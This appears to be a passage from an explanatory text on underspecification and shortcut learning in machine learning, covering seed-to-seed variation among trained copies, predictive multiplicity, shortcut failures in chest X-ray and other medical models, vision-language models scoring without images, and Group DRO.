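If a shortcut is the best fit to the training data, every copy should learn it and fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In an underspecified task, the shortcut and the intended rule may fit equally well, and the random seed can determine which one a copy learns. A developer could then, in principle, get the intended rule without losing any i.i.d. accuracy.

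In one case study, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On ordinary test photographs, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On strongly pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation 2.4 points, so some copies probably scored about 15 percent and others about 25. With 50,000 test photographs, independent errors on single photographs would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points, so the copies must have differed systematically. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict how well it would cope with pixelation.

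When the researchers made the photographs much brighter, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. The training data seem to constrain how a network handles brightness much more than how it handles pixelation.

Another case study tested for gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a large version of BERT five times, then trained each resulting model 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 copies had an accuracy between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. The researchers then tested them on sentences in which a pronoun could refer either to someone with a named profession or to someone else. The context makes the answer clear, but a model may also rely on whether men or women are more common in the profession.

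They calculated how closely each copy's preference for male or female pronouns followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so the data and procedure led every copy to use the stereotype to some degree, but the seed affected how much. Copies that followed it more closely were hardly more accurate on the ordinary test (a rank correlation of 0.08). Copies from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, which suggests that some of the difference arose before training on the task.

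### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on MultiNLI. All the copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top.

On MultiNLI's own test items, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1 percent of items on average. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on no more than about 73 percent, so the copies shared most of their mistakes. Of the 9,815 items, 6,526 were labeled correctly by all 100 copies and 526 were labeled incorrectly by all 100.

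The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, the set of sentence pairs in which matching words can mislead. The table shows four kinds of pair where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Premise and hypothesis | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
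| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| "The managers heard the secretary resigned" / "The managers heard the secretary" | 0% | 5% | 2% |

In the original HANS study, BERT was never right when the subject and object changed places. That score lies within the range in the first row. Another seed might have given a much higher score, so a single trained copy is weak evidence about what an architecture can learn.

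When the hypothesis used the premise's words and did follow from it, every copy was right at least 93 percent of the time. The copies that scored better on the misleading pairs therefore did not do so just by rarely answering "entailment". They could distinguish many of the misleading pairs from the valid ones, which requires some use of word order or grammar.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at any of many parameter settings that fit the data equally well, and that the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the copies that score high on HANS and the copies that score low lie in separate basins of the loss. Within a basin, the parameters of one copy can be changed gradually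 into those of another without passing through settings that fit the training data much worse.

Comparing copies of a model can miss a mistake they all share, as the passive sentences in the third row show. The copies answered almost none of these correctly, so any two of them must have agreed on at least 97 percent of the sentence pairs on average, counting only whether they answered "entailment" or not. Because of this shared mistake, they agreed more than on the ordinary test, where they chose among three labels.

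D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their five pretrained models, training each one 20 times on MultiNLI. Both the pretraining seed and the seed used for training on MultiNLI affected the HANS results. Accuracy on MultiNLI was almost useless for choosing a copy that would do well on HANS, since the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.07.

### Conflicting predictions about one person

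*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* defines predictive multiplicity as conflicting predictions from models that are about equally accurate. It measures these conflicts in two ways, both of which compare the most accurate model with all alternatives whose accuracy is within a chosen margin. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one alternative makes a different prediction. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a developer switched to a single alternative.

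Suppose 100 people each have two yes-or-no characteristics, with 25 people in each of the four combinations, and the outcome occurs only for people with exactly one "yes". A linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right. Four classifiers achieve this, each getting a different combination wrong. Switching from one to another changes 50 predictions, so the discrepancy is 50 percent. The ambiguity is 100 percent, because every person's prediction depends on which of the four classifiers the developer picks.

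The researchers applied these measures to classifiers that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, using COMPAS, a set of criminal records from the United States. The best linear classifier misclassified 32.7 percent of the people in the training data. Among classifiers at most one percentage point less accurate, the discrepancy was 17 percent and the ambiguity was 44 percent. In a related data set about violent crime, the ambiguity was 72.9 percent for African-Americans and 37.2 percent for white people.

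To get these figures, the researchers searched mathematically for the rivals that disagreed most with the best classifier. They also tried the simpler approach of training 1,100 classifiers with different amounts of regularisation, which found a discrepancy of only 7 percent and an ambiguity of 10 percent. Repeated training can therefore reveal conflicts but can't rule them out. The search, however, may find classifiers that no ordinary training run would produce, so its results describe what the data allow, not how much a developer's next model is likely to differ from the last one.

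### Retraining a model that is already in use

Developers often retrain a model when new data arrives. After retraining, a driver-monitoring system might miss distracted behaviour that it used to recognise, even if its overall accuracy has improved. Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) measured such changes in two ways in *Wisdom of the Ensemble*. Consistency is the share of inputs for which both versions of a model make the same prediction, and correct-consistency is the share that both versions get right. Correct-consistency is strict accuracy measured across two models instead of several wordings.

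They trained each model on three successively larger data sets and compared the three versions. They did the same with ensembles, which average the predictions of 20 separately trained models.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Correct-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Single | 85.8% | 85.4% | 79.9% |
| | Ensemble | 89.1% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Single | 67.6% | 67.2% | 57.8% |
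| | Ensemble | 75.6% | 85.7% | 71.3% |
| Questions sorted by topic (Yahoo! Answers) | Single | 63.7% | 88.5% | 60.4% |
| | Ensemble | 65.6% | 92.8% | 62.7% |

On CIFAR-100, a single model's accuracy is 9.8 points higher than its correct-consistency, so on average one version misclassified about one in seven of the photographs that another got right. For the ensemble, it was about one in seventeen. The versions differed in their training data as well as their seeds, so these changes do not all come from chance.

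On Yahoo! Answers, two versions of the single model agreed on 88.5 percent of the questions but were both right on only 60.4 percent, so they gave the same wrong topic to about 28 percent.

Training 20 models takes 20 times as long as training one. Wang and colleagues got almost the same results on CIFAR-100 in only four times as long as it takes to train one model. They saved several models at different points in each training run and discarded the less accurate ones.

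They also proved that retraining changes an ensemble's average probabilities by no more than it changes the members' probabilities on average. The proof does not extend to the final labels. Suppose three members give "cow" probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01, and after retraining the third gives 0.99 while the others stay the same. Two of the three members keep their label, but the ensemble's label changes because its average rises from 0.34 to 0.67. The evidence that ensembles improve label consistency is therefore experimental.

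Combining models into an ensemble also doesn't separate the intended rule from a shortcut. The 100 copies of BERT were right about pairs with swapped subjects and objects only 19 percent of the time on average, so a majority vote among them would probably be consistently wrong about most such pairs. D'Amour and colleagues also warn that averaging equally accurate models may give worse results in new settings than carefully choosing one of them.

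### Language models trained from several seeds

Since 2025, researchers have run similar comparisons on models that generate text. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten training runs for each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally similar across seeds, except for two runs of the largest model in which the loss suddenly jumped during training.

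The individual answers varied much more. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If the models chose each of four options equally often, two models would give the same answer to about 62 percent of questions at that level of kappa.

Agreement had been higher early on, with a kappa of about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the models had only just begun to do better than guessing. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar rise and fall when they compared five seeds of the same models. They measured how far the models' probabilities for the next word differed:

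- Up to about step 16, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every word.
- By about step 256, they had become much more alike, because they all predicted words according to how common each one is, whatever the context.
- From then until about step 2,000, they began to use the context and quickly grew apart, although each one kept getting better at prediction.
- After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

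The copies became more alike as they all learned a very crude rule. Further improvement at first made them less alike. At the end of training, they agreed most on common words and grammatical words such as "the", and least on rare words, nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Chance can also affect conclusions about training methods. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines whether language models benefit from training on artificial sequences of brackets before ordinary text. Across three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model, the gain in average benchmark score was stable, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A researcher with only one seed might have concluded that the brackets harmed the model's grammar.

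The usual error bars reflect only the limited number of test questions, so they do not cover variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed of a fine-tuning run produced about twice as much variation as those error bars indicate. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), accuracy on one language-inference task had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across five seeds. The same study found no sign that any seed was better across tasks, including 42, which is popularly believed to be especially good.

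However, one copy can score higher than another without being the better model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates real differences between copies from luck with a particular set of questions, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller size, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimate for an unlimited supply of similar questions was only 0.21. Picking the copies with the best validation scores hardly helped, since the top 15 percent were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For the larger size, most of the variation was real, as the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 on unlimited questions.

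Pretraining a model repeatedly is expensive, so nearly all the evidence comes from models far smaller than the strongest of 2026. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models became more alike, which suggests that seeds might matter less at greater scale. But their largest model had only 410 million parameters, so their result is weak evidence of how much copies of today's leading models would differ.

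### Raising agreement with explanations

If copies differ because labels alone don't determine the rule, extra information about the rule should make them more alike. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, tested this by giving each training picture an explanation, which marks the part of the picture that justifies its label. In one task, the pictures are simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones, and the explanation marks part of the head. In another, they are photographs of two similar bird species, and the explanation marks the beak.

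Their method alternates ordinary training on the labels with a second step. In that step, the network processes the picture with everything outside the marked region hidden, and training adjusts one layer so that the features from the full picture become more like those from the marked region. The table shows how often two models gave the same answer, averaged over ten models. The middle column is for an older method, which penalises a model for relying on pixels outside the marked region.

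| Task and number of training pictures | Labels only | Older method | Tao and Shokri's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox or cat, 50 | 56.0% | 60.0% | 92.7% |
| Fox or cat, 100 | 58.9% | 47.0% | 92.4% |
| Fox or cat, 500 | 78.2% | 70.7% | 94.4% |
| Triangle pointing up or down, 50 | 71.1% | 66.9% | 94.9% |
| Two species of bird, 60 | 58.4% | 75.3% | 87.0% |

Training on more labelled pictures also raised agreement among the models trained without explanations, as one would expect if extra examples eliminate some of the competing rules. But with 500 pictures, these models still agreed with each other less than models trained on 50 pictures with explanations.

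Tao and Shokri infer that the models trained with explanations most probably use the same reasons. That is plausible, but those reasons may be wrong. With 50 drawings of foxes and cats, these models were only about 75 percent accurate. If two such models agree on 92.7 percent of the drawings, both must be wrong on about 21 percent of them.

In a separate, more direct test of the rule, Tao and Shokri removed the bodies from the drawings, leaving only triangles and circles. Models trained on 50 drawings with labels alone classified 58.7 percent of these shapes correctly, compared with 77.2 percent for models trained with explanations. The explanations therefore seem to have helped the models learn more about the shape of the head, though these models still misclassified almost a quarter of the shapes.

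## Failures in hospitals and other new settings

Deployed models regularly receive data that differs from their training data, because hospitals, cameras and patients vary. Researchers study this by testing a trained model on data from another place, device or period. Unlike tests that use planted or edited patterns, these tests reveal failures that can harm people. But two hospitals differ in many ways at once, so researchers have to infer which difference caused a failure.

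### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to detect signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both.

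The table shows each network's AUC on new X-rays. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
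| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The network trained only at NIH and the one trained only at Mount Sinai each did significantly worse at the other hospital than at their own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on pooled data from the two and significantly lower, 0.815, in Indiana.

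The score of 0.931 is odd because the same network scored only 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone. It scored higher on the combined set because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai (34.2 percent of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2 percent). About 91 percent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of those without it came from NIH. In a random pair of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH about 73 percent of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone gets all these pairs right, and Zech and colleagues found that it reaches an AUC of 0.861.

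The network must have ranked about 98 percent or more of these mixed pairs correctly to score 0.931 on the pooled data. It is very unlikely to have done that from signs of disease, since it ranked only 73 to 81 percent of pairs correctly when both X-rays came from the same hospital.

This also changes how to interpret the lower score in Indiana, where recognising the hospital doesn't help because all the patients come from one system. The network scored 0.815 there, slightly above its score at either training hospital alone. This suggests that the pooled test had overstated how well the network could read X-rays anywhere, rather than that the network had become worse at reading them.

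### Recognising the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system from the X-ray. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, which appears in the corner of the picture. But the network did not need the token. When the researchers divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95 percent certainty. Differences in image processing or compression, which affect the whole picture, could explain this.

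Networks can also identify which department took an X-ray. At Mount Sinai, one network correctly sorted all 6,254 portable X-rays into those taken on the wards and those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia rates were 41.1 percent on the wards and 32.8 percent in the emergency department, so recognising the scanner would help a network predict pneumonia even within one hospital.

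These results show that the hospital is easy to detect, but not that the pneumonia networks relied on it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built five data sets, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. In every set, 5 percent of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
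|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. Unequal rates raised its score at the training hospitals by up to 0.16, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. It is uncertain whether unequal rates also made the network worse in Indiana, because the test had so few cases of pneumonia. The study's best evidence of a shortcut is this experiment, in which the researchers controlled the correlation themselves, much as in a test with a planted pattern.

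### Ordinary differences between hospitals

A model can score differently at two hospitals without using any shortcut. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, often too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai also used a looser labeling standard than the other two sites, counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility.

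Suppose a network detects 95 percent of severe cases and 60 percent of mild ones at every hospital. It will detect 88 percent of all cases at a hospital where four in five are severe, but only 67 percent where one in five is. The network classifies similar patients the same way at both hospitals, and the detection rates differ only because the mix of patients does.

The frequency of the disease has an even larger effect on what a positive result means. Zech and colleagues set each network's threshold so that it caught 95 percent of pneumonia cases. Among the patients that the Mount Sinai network flagged, 48 percent had pneumonia at Mount Sinai but only 1.4 percent did at NIH. A small part of this drop occurred because the network correctly cleared 43 percent of patients without pneumonia at Mount Sinai and only 18 percent at NIH. But even if it had cleared 43 percent at NIH, only about 2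 percent of the patients it flagged there would have had pneumonia, so nearly all of the drop comes from the rarity of the disease at NIH.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. They typically took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative X-rays from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore matched the label perfectly, as location did for the stars and moons.

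DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach by combining 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The resulting networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on the other data set, even though the Spanish positive and negative examples came from the same region.

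The researchers then tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models, which might be less likely to learn a shortcut, showed the same gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so the published X-rays might have shown more obvious disease. These results make a shortcut a more likely explanation, though they don't rule out every other difference between the patients.

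Editing the X-rays gave more direct evidence. The researchers swapped the markers that show left and right between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative X-ray's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold, and the positive one's fell by a factor of about 280. When they instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative X-ray's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive one's odds more. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the odds about 700-fold. These edits show that predictions for particular images depended strongly on markers or posture, but not how much of the networks' overall accuracy did.

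Testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both data sets. If either was correlated with COVID-19 in both, a network that relied on it would still score well at the new hospital.

Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube may do well at many hospitals, because treated patients at all of them have tubes. But it could miss emergency patients who have no tube yet and still need the diagnosis.

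Covering parts of the image can also miss shortcuts. *Mask of Truth* (2025) found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays with this method, but its scores showed no sign of them for glaucoma, an eye disease. A network may rely on a spurious feature within the region that doctors examine, so covering other regions would not expose it.

Better data collection seems to remove some of these patterns. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) searched four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found both in COVIDx, which was assembled by computer scientists, and neither in the three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, supplied the Spanish COVID-19 cases used by DeGrave and colleagues. Their networks still failed to generalise after training on those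 cases and negative X-rays from another collection, so the absence of these two patterns does not rule out others.

### Beer and refried beans in knee X-rays

In December 2024, the surgeon Peter Schilling and his colleagues Brandon Hill and Frances Koback published a study of a prediction task with no plausible medical basis. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the study used more than 25,000 X-rays from an arthritis research project. The networks did better than chance, though *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls their accuracy on refried beans only moderate.

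The researchers attribute the results to confounding patterns such as differences in equipment and clinical site. The networks could learn to predict the year of an X-ray. Attempts to stop a network from using one such pattern were only marginally successful, and the network tended to use another instead.

Nobody expects eating beans to leave signs in a knee, so any accuracy above chance must come from something correlated with eating them. That could be the scanner, but it could also be a trait such as age. *RoentMod* (2026), a paper on chest X-rays, notes that models can estimate age, sex and body size from an image, and people of different ages may eat differently. The knee study is therefore clear evidence that an accurate prediction need not reveal a medical relationship, but weaker evidence about which pattern the networks used.

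### Which camera took the photograph

Ordinary photographs also contain barely visible traces of the equipment that produced them. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (*Invisible Shortcuts*, 2026) studied vision encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They found that a simple classifier could use these numbers to predict the camera's make, the exposure time and the file's compression settings far better than chance.

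The traces can help a network predict the subject because photographers tend to use different equipment for different subjects. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures of football were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

To test whether the traces affect predictions, the researchers had each encoder match a photograph from one type of camera, such as a smartphone, to a picture of the same subject from another type. The other candidates showed different subjects. If the encoder ignored the camera, the type used for those other pictures wouldn't affect its matches. It did affect them, and the effect was larger for encoders trained on images with a stronger correlation between camera settings and subject.

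The researchers also planted a correlation between class and compression settings in ImageNet. They assigned each class one of 22 combinations of settings, then varied the share of images that followed this rule. As the share grew, networks became more accurate on test images compressed by the same rule. A strong correlation made them less accurate on the original test images. The networks also became better at detecting resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not tied to the classes, so the networks seem to have learned to use fine image traces in general.

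The natural association between compression and subject in ImageNet is much weaker, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a network trained on ImageNet was only mildly sensitive to compression. Adding random blur, colour changes and greyscale images to the training reduced this sensitivity and raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4 to 30.0 percent. But sketches have little colour, so greyscale training may have helped for reasons unrelated to the camera.

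### Medical questions without the picture

General-purpose models that accept both text and pictures now do well on medical exam questions. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these scores depend on the pictures, using diagnostic questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Without the pictures, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9 to 67.6 percent on the NEJM questions and only from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on the JAMA ones. Scoring this well without the pictures is not in itself a sign of a shortcut, because a doctor could also diagnose many of these patients from the written description.

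The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 got 66.3 percent right with the pictures and 37.7 percent without them. Random guessing would get 20 percent. GPT-4o got 3.4 percent right without the pictures because it usually refused to answer, which is arguably the better response.

The answer options seem to have provided much of the help. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones, GPT-5's accuracy without the picture fell to 20.0 percent, the level of chance. With the picture, it rose to 90.9 percent because the wrong options were easy to exclude. Perhaps the original options give the answer away, for instance if the wrong ones are all variations on the right one. Or GPT-5 may have been trained on the questions and recognised them by their options, since the question text often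 only asks for the diagnosis.

Reordering the options gave less convincing results. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 5.7 points (ten questions) without the picture and rose by 4.6 points (eight questions) with it. Gu and colleagues interpret the fall as reliance on the options' positions and say the rise may be due to chance. With so few questions involved, chance could explain either change.

In another test, the researchers changed the pictures in 40 questions so that a different option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent, which they take as evidence of brittle associations between pictures and answers. But a model that ignored the pictures would have kept its old answers and got nearly all the altered questions wrong, whereas GPT-5 followed the new picture about half the time. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder to interpret.

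*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models from 2025 kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the pictures or videos were missing. The models often described the missing picture as if it were there. These percentages make the models look more dependent on text than they are, because they include correct guesses. For example, a model that scored 65 percent on yes/no questions with pictures and 50 percent without them, the score expected from guessing, would keep 77 percent of its accuracy.

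Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. Without any X-rays, it scored higher than the leading models and radiologists on new questions from the benchmark. As with the classifiers that saw only the hypothesis in language tests, this result proves that the benchmark contains clues to the answers, but not that other models use them.

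Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training may do little to discourage a model from ignoring the picture. They prove that ignoring it increases the loss by the amount of information the picture adds about the answer beyond what the question provides. Suppose the wording makes "yes" the right answer 95 percent of the time and the picture always determines the answer. Ignoring the picture then adds only 0.29 bits of loss per question, compared with 1 bit if the wording gave no clue.

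*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested models on brain scans of 90 hospital patients instead of public benchmarks, which models may have memorised. Half the patients had glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, and half had tumours that had spread there from elsewhere. The models had to say which kind each patient had, or answer "unsure". The table shows results for contrast-enhanced scans.

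| Model | Accuracy | Diagnosis changes if the slices are in reverse order | Diagnosis changes if the prompt names the tumours in the other order | Diagnosis given with the tumour slices removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 60.0% | 7.8% | 14.4% | 31.1% |
| MedGemma, 27 billion parameters | 63.6% | 23.9% | 59.1% | 76.1% |

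MedGemma, the only model with special medical training, was the least consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, but it still named a tumour for more than half the patients after the researchers removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. GPT-5.4 was much more stable, with a flip rate of 5.6 percent, or only five patients. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, also found that MedGemma often kept answering as they blurred medical images or added noise, even though it could abstain.

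### When higher scores carry over

Despite these failures, i.i.d. tests are still useful. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many image models on new photographs of familiar objects, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. Models with higher i.i.d. accuracy generally had higher o.o.d. accuracy too, and the relation was nearly linear after a simple rescaling. It was weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue slides from a new hospital.

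This relation concerns how models rank, not how accurate they are. The correlation would be perfect even if every model lost exactly 20 points in a new setting. It is also a poor guide to differences among models with nearly equal i.i.d. scores. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of one network, for example, differed much more on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones.

Broader pretraining has reduced some failures. RoBERTa, which was pretrained more extensively than BERT, did far better on sentence pairs with the same words in a different order. But the main networks in both the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and this did not prevent their failures on chest X-rays.

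Models trained on the same data encounter the same correlations, which may be why their i.i.d. and o.o.d. scores usually rise together. This relation can reverse if the training data makes a shortcut more useful. In Zech and colleagues' experiment with unequal pneumonia rates, the network that scored highest at the training hospitals scored lowest in Indiana. Stojnić and colleagues found a similar reversal when they strengthened the link between compression and subject.

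For the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026, nobody outside the developers can run a true i.i.d. test, because the training data is mostly secret. Outside researchers can only check whether results on one benchmark carry over to another. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 32 models on diagnosing diseases from microscope images of tissue, using cases from a hospital's teaching collection and from published atlases. The models ranked similarly on both sources (correlation 0.83), but on diseases that both sources covered, the four proprietary models were 13 points less accurate on the atlas cases than on the hospital cases.

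The same study shows that a model can score well on a single attempt and still answer inconsistently. Each model answered every teaching question ten times, with the ten answer options in a different rotation each time. The best proprietary score on a single attempt was 78.3 percent, but no model answered more than 61.7 percent of the questions correctly in every rotation. Among open models, the corresponding figures were 50.6 and 17.9 percent.

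To test whether model rankings would change, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the picture. Gemini 3 Pro still ranked first on all three benchmarks, but the other two models swapped places on two of them. Accuracy fell sharply on a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, from 61.5 to 15.4 percent for GPT-5.1.

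That drop overstates how much the models depend on text, because the filter also removes questions that models answered correctly by luck. Three models guessing independently among five options would remove about half the questions (1 − 0.8³) even if the wording contained no clues. The filter also keeps questions whose wording misleads all three models. A model that gives the wording any weight can therefore score below chance on those questions, even if it also uses the picture.

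## Attempts to train models off a shortcut

Researchers have tried to stop models from relying on spurious patterns by reweighting the training examples, retraining part of the network, comparing data from several sources, or editing the data. Each attempt also tests where the problem lies. Most of these methods need information that is not in the training labels.

### Why the labels are not enough

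*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* contrasts two tasks, sorting pictures by bird and sorting them by habitat. If every waterbird in a training set is in front of water and every landbird is in front of land, both tasks have the same pictures with the same labels. A training procedure that uses only this data would produce the same model for both tasks, and that model would fail at one or both when shown a waterbird on land.

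Exceptions in the training data reduce this ambiguity but do not always remove it. An image of a waterbird on land with the label "waterbird" might be evidence that the label describes the bird, or it might be a labelling mistake in a task about habitats. Someone who knows the task can tell which.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues used Waterbirds to test group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

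minimise over θ: the maximum over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ are the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss on group g, such as waterbirds on land. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, then scales each example's influence by its group's weight. Training requires a group label for every example, but the trained model doesn't need labels for new inputs.

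A model's accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of its accuracies on each group, so it cannot be lower than its worst-group accuracy. Raising worst-group accuracy therefore protects against any change in how often birds and backgrounds occur together, but not against changes within a group, such as a new kind of background.

At first, Group DRO did little. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves Group DRO almost nothing to minimize. On the celebrity photographs, Group DRO and standard training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 percent. Sagawa and colleagues then penalized large parameters much more strongly, so that the network could no longer fit every example. Standard training then fit the rare groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0 to 21.3 percent. Group DRO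 reached 84.6 percent with the same kind of penalty.

Accuracy on the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land, was still 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the smallest group's loss and 0.03 to the largest group's. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5 percent.

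The table shows their results after a wider search over settings. "Equal sampling" means standard training that draws from every group equally often.

| Data set | Standard: worst group / average | Equal sampling: worst group / average | Group DRO: worst group / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% / 97.0% | 88.0% / 95.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| Celebrity photographs | 47.8% / 94.9% | 83.3% / 92.9% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
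| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 66.4% / 82.8% | 64.8% / 81.2% | 77.7% / 81.4% |

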